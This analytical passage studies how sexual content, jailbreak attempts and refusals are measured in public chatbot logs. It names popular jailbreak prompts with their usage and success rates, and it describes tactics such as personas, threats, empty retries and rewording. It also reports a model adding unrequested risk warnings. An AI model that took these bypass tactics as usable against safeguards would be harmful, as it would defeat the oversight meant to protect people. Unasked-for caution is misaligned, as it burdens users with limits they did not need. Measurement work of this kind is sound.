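| Category | Conversations | Share of flagged conversations |
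|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 33,968 | 62.4% |
| Harassment | 21,167 | 38.9% |
| Violence | 9,499 | 17.5% |
| Hate | 3,591 | 6.6% |
| Self-harm | 863 | 1.6% |

A conversation can fall into several categories. Sexual conversations make up 62 percent of the flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M but only 3.4 percent of the whole dataset.

The 88.5 and 62.4 percent figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts user turns and the second counts conversations, including those in which only the model's replies triggered the classifier.

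Sexual content also varied widely among the models in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Vicuna-33B produced replies flagged as sexual in 6,279 of its 31,111 conversations (20 percent), while the smaller Vicuna-13B did so in 10,941 of 490,712 (2.2 percent). Users sent flagged messages in 23 percent of conversations with the larger model and 3 percent with the smaller one. Different safety training is unlikely to explain the gap, because neither model had any. The pattern could come from a few people who preferred the larger model for erotica or from several hundred, and the released file has no user identifiers to show which.

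### Why studies of WildChat disagree

Published shares of fiction and sexual content in WildChat differ by large factors. Willison, in *What do people really ask chatbots?*, summarizes a Washington Post analysis that put 21 percent of 458 randomly chosen queries under creative writing and role-play. Other studies give both higher and lower figures:

| Source | What it counted | Fiction or creative writing | Sexual content |
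|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Fiction in the Wild* | English conversations, first release | 34% | 10% |
| *AI Fiction in the Wild* | One English conversation per user | 7.1% | – |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | English prompts of at least 20 words, full 4.8M log | 10.8% | 8.5% |
| Willison | 458 queries | 21% | – |
| Hicke and Tomlinson | Average for light users, public 4.8M log | 21.6% | 0.4% |

The reported shares differ partly because studies used different releases of the data. *AI Fiction in the Wild* reports that 94,870 of its English conversations were flagged, 67,744 of them fiction. The ordinary public release leaves out all flagged conversations. Removing them here would lower fiction's share from 34 to about 27 percent, and the share of explicit conversations much more.

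Researchers sometimes remove this material twice. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes WildChat as 1,039,785 transcripts, the size of the full first release, but started from 478,498 English ones. Removing flagged conversations from the data used in *AI Fiction in the Wild* would leave nearly the same number, 478,583, so *Invisible failures* probably started from the smaller public file, which excludes them. It then dropped conversations tagged as explicit or adversarial and those where the model refused immediately. Its sample of 100,000 suits its purpose of finding failures that users don't notice, but can't be used to estimate a refusal rate or the share of sexual content.

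Deshmukh and colleagues found a share of 10.8 percent, much lower than that in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, even though they used the full log, including flagged conversations. They counted only requests to generate a story, while *AI Fiction in the Wild* counted anything not grounded in fact. They also counted prompts rather than conversations, and their log includes the later bursts of scripted traffic. Their judge found every story prompt in a test of 100, but its precision was only 0.78, so the true share is probably nearer 8 percent.

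Story prompts were heavily concentrated among a minority of addresses in this larger log too. The 275,635 prompts came from 14,404 addresses, with a mean of 19 per address but a median of 2. Of these prompts, 43.5 percent were labeled explicit, compared with 8.5 percent of the whole log. The label also covered fetish content and body humor, so it was somewhat broader than "sexual".

The lowest figure for sexual content, 0.4 percent, comes from Hicke and Tomlinson, who gave each conversation only one main topic. Their "adult" category covers searching for, consuming or producing pornography. An erotic story had to go under either that category or creative writing, and their judge could easily have chosen creative writing. Mireshghallah and colleagues allowed several labels, so a conversation could count as both a story and erotic. Hicke and Tomlinson also used the public release, which leaves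 out flagged conversations, and removed every address with more than 161 conversations, which would exclude many of the heaviest fiction writers.

Hicke and Tomlinson's 21.6 percent for creative writing is harder to reconcile with the 7.1 percent in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, because both figures give light users much more weight than a count of conversations does. Hicke and Tomlinson included all languages and counted poems and songs as well as stories. They also treated every address as a separate user, so a fiction writer who often changed address would count as many light users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* tried to merge such addresses. Before judging any conversations, it also excluded those containing certain words, such as "Midjourney", "Python" and "email", which probably removed some stories. The 7.1 percent therefore shows how strongly heavy users affect the share of fiction under one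 definition, but it isn't a precise estimate of how many WildChat users want stories.

### Role-play and sexual content in mainstream products

Role-play is much rarer in ChatGPT than fiction is in WildChat. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary of OpenAI's 2025 usage paper, puts games and role-play at 0.4 percent of messages and relationships and personal reflection at 1.9 percent. Role-players often send many messages in one conversation, so role-play's share of conversations may be even lower. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes a broader category, "Expressing", which accounts for 11 percent of usage and includes personal reflection, exploration and play.

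Neither figure measures sexual content. An erotic story could count as writing, and a sexual conversation with an imagined partner could count as role-play or as a relationship. The 0.4 percent is therefore not an upper limit on sexual use of ChatGPT.

Microsoft's Bing Copilot provides a more direct comparison, because Hicke and Tomlinson labeled its conversations with the same categories they used for WildChat. These are the average shares of conversations whose main topic was "adult":

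| Days active | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 11–25 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 26 or more | 0.2% | 0.7% |

On Copilot, heavy users raised adult topics about a third as often as light users. Because heavy users also had more conversations per day, counting conversations would give a lower share of adult topics than counting users. In WildChat, adult topics were more common among the heaviest users, although that group is small and its figure less certain. An analyst therefore can't use WildChat to predict whether heavy users will raise or lower the share on Copilot.

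The products may explain the difference. Copilot is attached to a search engine, and someone who searches it once for pornography may never return. Other people may want erotica regularly but leave after a refusal, which would keep them among the light users. Hicke and Tomlinson's figures can't distinguish these explanations.

On services that allow sexual role-play, the relationship could run the other way. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) analyzed posts by people who felt addicted to chatbots and found that being able to customize sexual content seemed to reinforce repeated use. Because the posts came from people who already felt addicted, they suggest how sexual use can become heavy use but can't show how often this happens.

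*Me and My Bot* (2026) studied Reddit communities for users of AI companions. Sexual role-play was the main subject of fewer than 8 percent of the posts about relationships with chatbots, while companionship and romance were each about six times as common. The posts are weak evidence of what share of users' conversations with chatbots is sexual. Some of these communities ban explicit posts, and people may not want to discuss their sexual use with strangers. A post mainly about romance could also mention sex without counting toward the 8 percent.

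### Whether company reports undercount erotica

*AI Fiction in the Wild* argues that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic are incomplete because they don't mention erotic or pornographic content, even though journalists and researchers have documented plenty of it. The paper suggests that the companies may have put this content under a broad heading such as content creation, and notes that they have little financial reason to draw attention to it. Mireshghallah and colleagues made a similar complaint about academic work, saying that much of it ignored erotic stories or played down how common they were.

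The omission is a good reason not to treat a missing category as zero, but it doesn't show that the hidden share is large. Microsoft's data had an adult category, which came to less than 1 percent for every group of Copilot users, although counting only one topic per conversation lowered that figure. Anthropic also gave a figure for romantic or sexual role-play, below 0.1 percent of conversations, in a June 2025 report on how people use Claude for support, advice and companionship. But that report excluded content-creation tasks such as story writing, where most of WildChat's explicit content is found.

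WildChat's share of erotica may also be unusually high because other services restrict it. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that people may have used WildChat for erotica and jailbreaking because OpenAI would see the site's address instead of theirs and couldn't ban them. If so, some of WildChat's erotica comes from people who avoided asking for it on ChatGPT, and the two services could have very different shares even if OpenAI reported everything.

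A company could settle much of this without releasing any conversations. It would need to publish the share of conversations with any sexual content, the same share averaged over users, and the number of flagged conversations it removed before sampling.

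## Identifying jailbreak attempts and counting the people behind them

Some studies count any toxic or sexual message as a jailbreak attempt, even if the user just asked for an erotic story. Others count only prompts written to get around a refusal, and some include people who test a chatbot's limits for fun. Estimates of the jailbreaking rate can differ more than tenfold depending on the definition.

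### Disallowed requests, jailbreak attempts and harmless tests

In a jailbreak attempt, a user asks for something the model is supposed to refuse, such as working malware, and adds something meant to get around the refusal. A user who asks plainly and gives up when refused has requested disallowed content but has not attempted a jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses this narrower definition, describing jailbreaks as adversarial prompts designed to overcome a model's refusal training and obtain harmful help.

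In a harmless test, the user mainly wants to see what the chatbot will do. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) collects 609 prompts based on conversations that users of a social chatbot had posted on a Korean forum. It presents these conversations as jailbreak attempts, though many of the users were testing the chatbot or playing with it. By contrast, Anthropic's 2026 proposal for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks excludes prompts that get Claude to reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), which the company publishes anyway.

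People also try to get around refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic says it deliberately lets the safety classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model block some benign cybersecurity requests to catch dangerous ones more reliably. A programmer might reword one of these benign requests after it is blocked.

A log shows what someone asked for, and often whether they tried to get around a refusal, but rarely why. Two people can paste the same jailbreak prompt, one for the forbidden answer and the other out of curiosity. The safest approach is therefore to label the content of a request separately from any attempt to get around a refusal, and to treat any judgment about motive as a guess.

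Merging jailbreak labels with other labels loses information that a study of refusals needs. *CourtGuard* describes this problem with ToxicChat, which labels toxicity and jailbreaking separately. Combining the two into one "safe" or "unsafe" verdict causes disagreements, especially when the model refused the attempt, because the prompt is adversarial but the reply is safe. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* went further and excluded jailbreak attempts, sexual requests and unclear inputs from its WildChat sample as one group.

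### How the definition changes the count

In *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), about three quarters of the toxic prompts were not jailbreak attempts. The researchers took 10,166 opening prompts from the public demo of Vicuna, one of the sources of LMSYS-Chat-1M. They used software to screen out prompts that were very unlikely to be toxic and labeled the rest by hand, counting every jailbreak attempt as toxic. They found that 7.10 percent were toxic and 1.75 percent were jailbreak attempts.

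The gap is wider in LMSYS-Chat-1M itself. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched its 1.5 million English user messages for phrases typical of jailbreak prompts and found them in 0.43 percent, while OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged 3.65 percent. A language model checked a sample of the matches and judged 82 percent genuine, which lowers the estimate to 0.35 percent.

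A phrase search misses attempts that are worded differently, so the true share is probably higher. The 1.75 percent in ToxicChat is also evidence of a higher share, although it covers only opening prompts, where attempts are more common. Zeng and colleagues found coercive wording, a category that includes jailbreaks, in 1.14 percent of opening messages and 0.53 percent of second messages.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) defined a jailbreak much more broadly, as any conversation that produces harmful content, whatever the user intended. In practice, it counted a success if both the user's and the model's messages scored as toxic, and a failure if only the user's did. Across six combined datasets, including WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, this gave 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures among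 2.2 million conversations.

| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Toxic opening prompts | 7.10% |
| Creo and colleagues | Conversations with toxic user messages | 5.0% |
| Zeng and colleagues | User messages flagged by OpenAI's classifier | 3.65% |
| Lin and colleagues | Opening prompts that attempt a jailbreak | 1.75% |
| Creo and colleagues | Conversations with toxic messages on both sides | 1.6% |
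| Zeng and colleagues | User messages with jailbreak phrases | 0.43% |

Creo and colleagues judged jailbreaks by outcome rather than intent because intent is hard to measure in a log. But their rule counts an insult as a failed jailbreak, and it treats a politely worded jailbreak as a normal conversation even if it worked. Counting only successes would also make the result depend on the model. In WildChat, they found that replies became less toxic in June 2023 while users' messages stayed about as toxic as before, so successful jailbreaks could become rarer even if people tried just as often.

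Knowing where a conversation came from isn't enough to identify it as a jailbreak attempt either. Creo and colleagues read a sample of conversations from two public events where people tried to break chatbots, and from a site where users shared their wildest conversations. Most of the conversations were not jailbreak attempts. People were asking general knowledge questions or testing what the chatbot could do.

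### Seven copied prompts in WildChat

Many WildChat users copied their jailbreak prompts word for word from the internet. Zhao and colleagues picked out the seven most prominent prompts in the first release and counted the users who sent each one. Dividing occurrences by users gives the last column:

| Prompt | Occurrences | Users | Occurrences per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 |
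| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 |

Narotica was the most common jailbreak prompt by occurrences, but it ranked third by number of users, behind Do Anything Now and NsfwGPT. Do Anything Now had two and a half times as many users as Narotica. A fairly small group used Narotica repeatedly, so occurrence counts alone overstate its popularity on the site.

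The seven prompts occur 9,845 times, which is just under 1 percent of the log's conversations if each occurrence was in a different conversation. The user counts add up to 1,297, but some people probably tried several prompts, so there were between 531 and 1,297 distinct users, or 0.26 to 0.63 percent of the log's addresses. On average, each user sent prompts from this set at least 7.6 times, while the average WildChat address has about five conversations of any kind.

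A few extremely heavy users could still be raising these averages. One person might have sent Narotica 3,000 times and the other 210 only about four times each. The table also counts IP addresses rather than people, and it leaves out less popular prompts and those that people wrote themselves.

Repeated use affects the apparent success rate too. Zhao and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if either of two classifiers flagged the reply. By this measure, Narotica succeeded 62 percent of the time and Do Anything Now 16 percent. The seven prompts together succeeded 52 percent of the time across all 9,845 occurrences. Weighting each prompt by its number of users instead lowers the average to 44 percent, because Do Anything Now counts for more.

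A reply can go unflagged without being a refusal, because someone can paste a jailbreak prompt, then ask a harmless question and get a harmless answer. This may partly explain Do Anything Now's low success rate.

LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers, so nobody can make the same table for it. Zeng and colleagues could only count distinct texts. The 6,403 messages they found with jailbreak phrases contain 2,199 different texts, and one version of Do Anything Now occurs 191 times. If its senders repeated themselves as much as WildChat's Do Anything Now users, about 43 people sent those 191 copies.

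### Attempts by model in LMSYS-Chat-1M

Zheng and colleagues published counts of jailbreak attempts for seven models in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They counted a conversation as an attempt if OpenAI's classifier flagged any of the user's messages. The rates below are these counts divided by each model's total:

| Model | Conversations | Attempts | Attempt rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 | 22.8% |
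| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 | 5.0% |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 | 4.9% |
| Claude-2 | 2,241 | 78 | 3.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 | 3.2% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7,578 | 175 | 2.3% |

"Attempt" is a misleading word for many of these conversations. Vicuna and Alpaca had no safety training, so users often had no refusal to get around, and a plain request for erotica counted as an attempt. Long conversations are also more likely to be counted as attempts.

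Vicuna-33B's rate of flagged conversations was 22.8 percent, compared with 3.2 percent for Vicuna-13B. About 6,300 extra flagged conversations would account for the difference. Zheng and colleagues warn that they left duplicate and similar prompts in the counts, so a script or a few persistent users could have produced many of these conversations.

The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo depends on far fewer conversations. Removing 204 flagged conversations from GPT-4's total would lower its rate to 2.3 percent, and two or three heavy users could have produced that many.

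Zeng and colleagues tested whether such differences come from the models or from their users. They compared opening messages, which users write before the model has replied, with later ones. Across 24 models, the share of messages flagged as harassing or hateful ranged from 0.20 to 7.03 percent for opening messages, but only from 0.34 to 2.26 percent for later ones. Most of the variation was therefore present before the models had replied.

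Duplicates explained part of the variation in rates among opening messages. The highest rate was 36 times the lowest, and removing repeated openings reduced this to 15 times. The 36-fold ratio is unreliable because the lowest rate is based on only six flagged messages, but rates still varied more for opening messages than for later ones without the duplicates.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the differences come mostly from the users each model attracts. The public file can't show whether different people chose each model or the same people sent different prompts to different models. It also doesn't separate chats where the user chose the model from contests between anonymous models. This test measured harassment and hate, but most of Vicuna-33B's flagged replies were sexual, so it is only indirect evidence about that model.

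The mix of users can also distort comparisons of how easily models are jailbroken. In the log, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave flagged replies in 94 conversations, equal to 54 percent of its number of jailbreak attempts, compared with 30 percent for GPT-4. But when Zheng and colleagues tested both models on the same 50 jailbreak conversations, each gave a flagged reply 34 percent of the time. With only 50 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the models may still differ. Still, the test shows that the 24-point gap in the log could come largely from what people asked each model.

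### Disagreement between classifiers

All of these counts depend on the classifier, and different classifiers flag different messages. Zhao and colleagues ran two on WildChat's first release, OpenAI's moderation tool and an open-source program called Detoxify:

| Flagged by | User turns | Chatbot turns |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 8.12% | 3.91% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| Either | 10.46% | 6.58% |
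| Both | 3.73% | 2.50% |

At least one of the two tools flagged 10.46 percent of user turns as toxic, but only 3.73 percent were flagged by both, about a third as many. Zhao and colleagues read examples that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so the higher figure is probably closer to the true rate.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of what both tools missed. OpenAI's classifier flagged 46 percent (3.73 / 8.12) of the turns that Detoxify flagged. If it flagged the same share of all toxic turns, and every flag was correct, about 13 percent of turns (6.05 / 0.46) would be toxic. False positives would make this estimate too high. It would be too low if the tools tend to miss the same messages, which seems likely for toxic requests in polite language.

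Toxicity classifiers are even less suitable for finding jailbreak attempts, because a jailbreak prompt may contain no offensive words. On ToxicChat's test set, Lin and colleagues found that OpenAI's tool caught 10.5 percent of the jailbreak attempts, and Perspective, a widely used tool for moderating online comments, caught 1.2 percent. A model trained on ToxicChat's own examples caught 83.5 percent, so the low figures are due more to what the older tools were built for than to the difficulty of the task. OpenAI has updated its classifier since 2023, so the current version may do better.

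More recent data shows similar disagreement. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly between April 2023 and October 2025. Detoxify flagged 4.1 percent of user turns as toxic, and OpenAI's classifier flagged 2.9 percent. People choose what to share, so neither figure estimates how common toxic messages are in private use.

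The choice of tool also changed how the chatbots compared. Detoxify flagged Claude's replies as toxic more than four times as often as ChatGPT's (6.4 versus 1.4 percent), while OpenAI's classifier flagged them at about the same rate (3.1 versus 2.9 percent). The sample had only 946 Claude conversations, so a few unusual ones could have had a large effect.

### Recent figures from deployed chatbots

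The tables for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M describe free websites in 2023 and early 2024. WildChat's successor runs to July 2025. According to figures in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, about a third of conversations in the successor's full log were flagged, compared with a fifth in the first release. This doesn't mean that a third of users were attempting jailbreaks, because most flags in the first release were for sexual content, and Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes of templated traffic in the later months.

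The most direct estimate of how many people have tried to get around a refusal comes from a survey. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly in mid-2024 and asked whether they had ever tried to make a chatbot produce something it had deliberately refused. Of these, 114 said they had done so once and 117 several times, together 25 percent of the sample. Among the 351 people who remembered a refusal, two thirds had tried to get around one.

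Their motives were mostly mild. About equal numbers wanted to be entertained, to explore the chatbot's limits, or to get specific information, and many gave more than one reason. One participant needed a gory scene for a book they were writing, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Grosse and Ebert count all these cases as jailbreaking but question whether the word suits most of them.

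Even if a quarter of users have tried a jailbreak, attempts can be a very small share of conversations. If each of them tries once and every user has 200 conversations, attempts make up about 0.1 percent of the total. In WildChat, a small group of users sent the same jailbreak prompts repeatedly, but the survey suggests that many more people try once or twice. The repeat senders make up most of a count of jailbreak conversations but only a small part of a count of people who have ever tried.

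OpenAI's published figures count replies that break its rules, not jailbreak attempts. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, the company took a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in each. It estimated that 0.07 percent of the new model's replies would break OpenAI's rules on sexual content. On a separate set of deliberately difficult conversations, the figure was 5.2 percent. Both figures leave out attempts that the model refused, and they can include bad replies to ordinary requests.

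Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million in its January 2026 update for the previous six months. The total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the accounts were used for jailbreak attempts. The increase may also come more from stricter enforcement, or from automated networks in which one operator can open thousands of accounts, than from more people breaking the rules.

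## How refusals and boundary-related values come to be overcounted

A few persistent users can make refusals, and values such as "harm prevention", look more common than they are for a typical user. It could happen like this:

1. People who ask for things the model refuses open more conversations than other users.
2. After a refusal, some of them open a new conversation and ask again.
3. The model gives reasons for each refusal, so value extraction, in which a language model names the values shown in a reply, produces labels such as "ethical boundaries".
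4. Researchers discard objective conversations, so the refusals become a larger share of what is left.

There is some evidence for each step, but nobody has followed the whole chain in one log.

### Whether refused users are heavier users

A per-conversation rate overcounts refusals only if the people who receive them have more conversations than average. Jailbreakers in WildChat seem to have more, judging by how often they reused the best-known jailbreak prompts.

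Risky requests in general also come mostly from returning addresses. Kireyev collected 36,410 WildChat conversations with the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo in which the opening message had at least a slight score for unsafe content. These conversations came from 4,483 addresses, an average of about eight each, and 93 percent of the conversations came from addresses that appeared more than once. The model refused 16 percent of the opening messages and 42 percent of the riskiest ones.

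These figures make it likely that people who get refused are heavier users, but they don't prove it. The returning addresses may mostly send mildly risky prompts that the model answers, while the riskiest prompts come from people who try once. Settling the question would require calculating a refusal rate for each address.

### What users do after a refusal

Retrying can greatly raise the measured refusal rate. Suppose 1,000 people each want one thing, and the model always helps 990 of them but refuses each of the other ten 90 percent of the time. If nobody retries, there are 1,000 conversations and about nine refusals, a rate of 0.9 percent. If each of the ten keeps opening new conversations until the model helps, they need ten attempts each on average. The log then has about 1,090 conversations and 90 refusals, a rate of 8.3 percent, although the model is no stricter than before. The average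 of each user's own refusal rate falls slightly, to about 0.7 percent, because everyone eventually gets an answer.

That is an extreme case. If only half of the refusals lead to another attempt, the per-conversation rate is about 1.6 percent.

If refused users leave instead of retrying, counting by conversation understates how common refusals are. Suppose the 990 satisfied people have five conversations each and the other ten leave after one. Only about 0.2 percent of conversations then contain a refusal, although the per-user rate is still 0.9 percent.

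The best evidence comes from Kireyev's study, Refusal Aversion in the Wild, which uses the randomness in chatbots' replies. A model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers the same one. For example, ten WildChat conversations open with an identical request for a cartoon episode in which one character hypnotizes another into acting like a dog. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and complied once. If users behave differently after refusals than after answers to the same prompt, the prompt can't be the reason.

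Kireyev compared whether users sent another message after the first reply. The main method works as follows:

1. Represent each opening prompt by its embedding and its score for unsafe content.
2. Use similar conversations to predict how likely the user would have been to continue if the model had answered.
3. For each refused conversation, subtract this prediction from what happened, counting 1 if the user continued and 0 if not.
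4. Average the differences, with a correction for errors in the predictions for similar prompts that the model did answer.

In one of the nine refused cartoon conversations, the predicted chance that the user would continue was 29 percent. The user stopped, so the conversation contributes a difference of −0.29.

The study covers 15 models in 19 "cells", each pairing one model with one set of conversations. Nine cells come from LMSYS-Chat-1M and ten from the full version of WildChat, which includes flagged conversations. The analysis uses only English conversations whose opening message had at least a slight score for unsafe content. Thirteen cells had enough data for a precise estimate. Llama-2-13B-chat was among those that did not, because it refused 68 percent of the risky prompts and left too few answered ones for comparison.

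In seven of the 13 cells, a refusal made users significantly less likely to continue:

| Model | Log | Change in the chance of continuing (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky prompts | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky prompts | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33B | LMSYS-Chat-1M | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
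| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky prompts | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general sample | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | LMSYS-Chat-1M | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky prompts | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |

The other six estimates can't be distinguished from zero.

A simple comparison of refused and answered conversations would have exaggerated the effect of refusals on whether users continue, because people who send risky prompts tend to stop early whatever the reply. For the model Koala-13B, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but the difference shrank to 3 points after the adjustment. The adjusted estimates could still be wrong if the embedding misses something that affects both the model's reply and the user's persistence, such as a subtle jailbreak phrase. In six of the 13 cells, such a hidden factor would have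 to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result.

The 13 cells contain 22,242 conversations that began with a refusal, and users sent another message in only 3,046 of them, or 14 percent. Kireyev had a language model classify these messages. Most of the non-empty ones were further attempts to get an answer: 58 percent repeated or rephrased the refused request, and 20 percent tried a jailbreak tactic such as a persona or a threat. Only 10 percent moved to a new topic.

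The only clearly positive estimate was the 8.2-point increase for GPT-3.5 Turbo in WildChat, and its interval includes zero once conversations are grouped by address. Kireyev attributes the estimate to a group of persistent users, and two findings support this. First, 41 percent of the messages that followed a refusal in these conversations were empty. An empty message makes the model reply again, and in a spot check the new reply often contained what the model had just refused to provide. Second, the estimate fell to 1.9 points, with an interval that included zero, when Kireyev compared only prompts from different addresses.

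Kireyev measured only whether people continued the same conversation, so the main result does not rule out that refused users retry. Someone who closes the chat, opens a new one and pastes the prompt again counts as having stopped. This kind of retry matters most for a per-conversation rate, because ten refusals count ten times when they are spread over ten conversations instead of once.

The study also contains evidence of these new attempts, though it wasn't designed to measure them. As a check, Kireyev paired refused prompts with similar prompts that the model had answered. In the three largest WildChat cells, both prompts came from the same address in 77 to 84 percent of the pairs. The GPT-3.5 Turbo cell had 2,613 refused conversations and 739 pairs, and in most of those pairs the two prompts were almost word for word the same. So for roughly a fifth of the refusals, the same address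 had also sent a similar prompt and received an answer. In one pair, a user had pasted the same "Do Anything Now" jailbreak prompt twice in a month, and the model refused one copy and answered the other.

This shows that people resubmit refused prompts in new conversations, but not that the refusals cause them to. The answered copy may have come first, and many WildChat users repeat prompts that the model answers, especially requests for stories. An analyst could check by sorting each address's conversations by time and comparing how often a near-copy follows a refusal with how often one follows an answer. Kireyev doesn't report this comparison.

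### Why refusals produce boundary-related labels

Models usually give a moral reason when they refuse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and had GPT-5.5 classify the replies. The models refused 77 percent of the time. They called the request harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong in 70 percent of these refusals, cited their rules in 6 percent, said they lacked the ability in 1 percent, and gave no reason in 23 percent.

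Models differ widely in how they explain refusals, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a moral reason in 92 percent of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 percent of its own. A study that extracts values from these refusals would probably find many more boundary-related values for Claude, even if the two models refused equally often. Comparisons over time have the same problem. OpenAI's later models apologize less and judge the request more, so values such as "harm prevention" could become more common in ChatGPT's replies even if its refusal rate stayed the same.

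Studies of Claude's values are therefore especially exposed to repeated refusals. In "Values in the Wild", Huang and colleagues ran a second extraction that counted only values Claude had stated outright, and compared it with the kind of response Claude had given:

| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of subjective conversations | Share of these with a stated value |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 59.2% |
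| Mild support | 14.5% | 56.9% |
| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% | 35.9% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 84.1% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 74.2% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 91.4% |
| User expressed no values | 35.7% | 36.9% |

Strong resistance, including outright refusals, occurred mostly when users tried to get harmful, explicit or unethical content, such as hacking techniques. These attempts probably broke Anthropic's usage rules.

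Counting stated values gives refusals extra weight. The figures in the table imply that strong resistance makes up about 5.3 percent of the conversations in which Claude stated a value, compared with 3.0 percent of all subjective conversations. "Helpfulness" drops from 23.4 percent of conversations in the main extraction to 2.5 percent among stated values. "Harm prevention" is not in the main top ten, but it is the tenth most common stated value, at 0.9 percent.

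The main extraction doesn't have this bias, because it also counts values that Claude only demonstrates. It found at least one value in 97.2 percent of conversations with strong resistance and in 98.1 percent of those where the user expressed no values. Refusals don't make the extraction more likely to find a value, but they strongly affect which values it finds. The odds of strong resistance were about 70 times as high when Claude expressed "harm prevention", and 49 times as high for "ethical boundaries". If "harm prevention" appeared in 2 percent of subjective conversations, an odds ratio of 70 would mean that more than half of the conversations where it appeared involved strong resistance. The count for such a concentrated label depends heavily on a small part of the log and on whoever produced it.

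Huang described the same pattern in VentureBeat's *Anthropic just analyzed 700000 Claude conversations*, saying that Claude rarely expresses values such as harm prevention in daily use but "if pushed, will defend them". This is good evidence about how Claude behaves when people push it, but the number of times the label appears also depends on how often they push.

Value extraction may miss caution in ordinary replies, though this is less certain. Suppose someone asks how to clean an oven, and the chatbot leaves out a method that produces dangerous fumes. The extraction might record "thoroughness" or "helpfulness" and nothing about safety. Huang and colleagues' human check didn't use replies with known implicit values, so we can't say how many boundary-related values the method misses in replies that comply.

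Boundary-related values also appear in conversations with ordinary users. In its 2026 study of Claude's values, Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 often warned people of risks they hadn't asked about. The study controlled for what users asked, so a different mix of requests is less likely to explain the model's lean toward caution. Some of the difference between models probably reflects how they treat ordinary users.

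One coding rule increases the count of refusals. Huang and colleagues used a model to sort the responses and told it to choose "strong resistance" if Claude refused or declined to answer at any point. So if Claude refuses once, the user rephrases, and Claude then helps for twenty messages, the conversation should still count as strong resistance. People who keep trying until they succeed would produce many conversations like this.

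### How the subjectivity filter changes the percentage

Strong resistance in 3.0 percent of the subjective conversations in "Values in the Wild" comes to about 9,250 conversations. The same conversations give very different percentages depending on the denominator:

| Denominator | Conversations | Strong resistance |
|---|---|---|
| All sampled conversations | 700,000 | 1.3%, if the discarded ones held none |
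| Subjective conversations | 308,210 | 3.0% |
| Subjective conversations in which the user expressed values | about 198,000 | 4.7% |

Adding mild resistance raises the first figure to 2.4 percent and the second to 5.4 percent.

The 1.3 percent is a minimum, because some of the discarded conversations probably contained refusals. A request for working malware has a checkable answer, so the filter might well classify it as objective. If Claude had strongly resisted the user in 1 percent of the discarded conversations, the overall share would be 1.9 percent. The filter would have left the percentage unchanged only if the discarded conversations had the same 3.0 percent rate as the ones it kept.

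The filter is sensible for a study of values, and none of this makes the 3.0 percent wrong. But the figure misleads when people quote it without the denominator. VentureBeat, for example, reported that Claude actively resisted user values "in 3% of conversations", under a headline about 700,000 conversations. A reader would probably take this to mean 21,000 conversations, more than twice the actual number.

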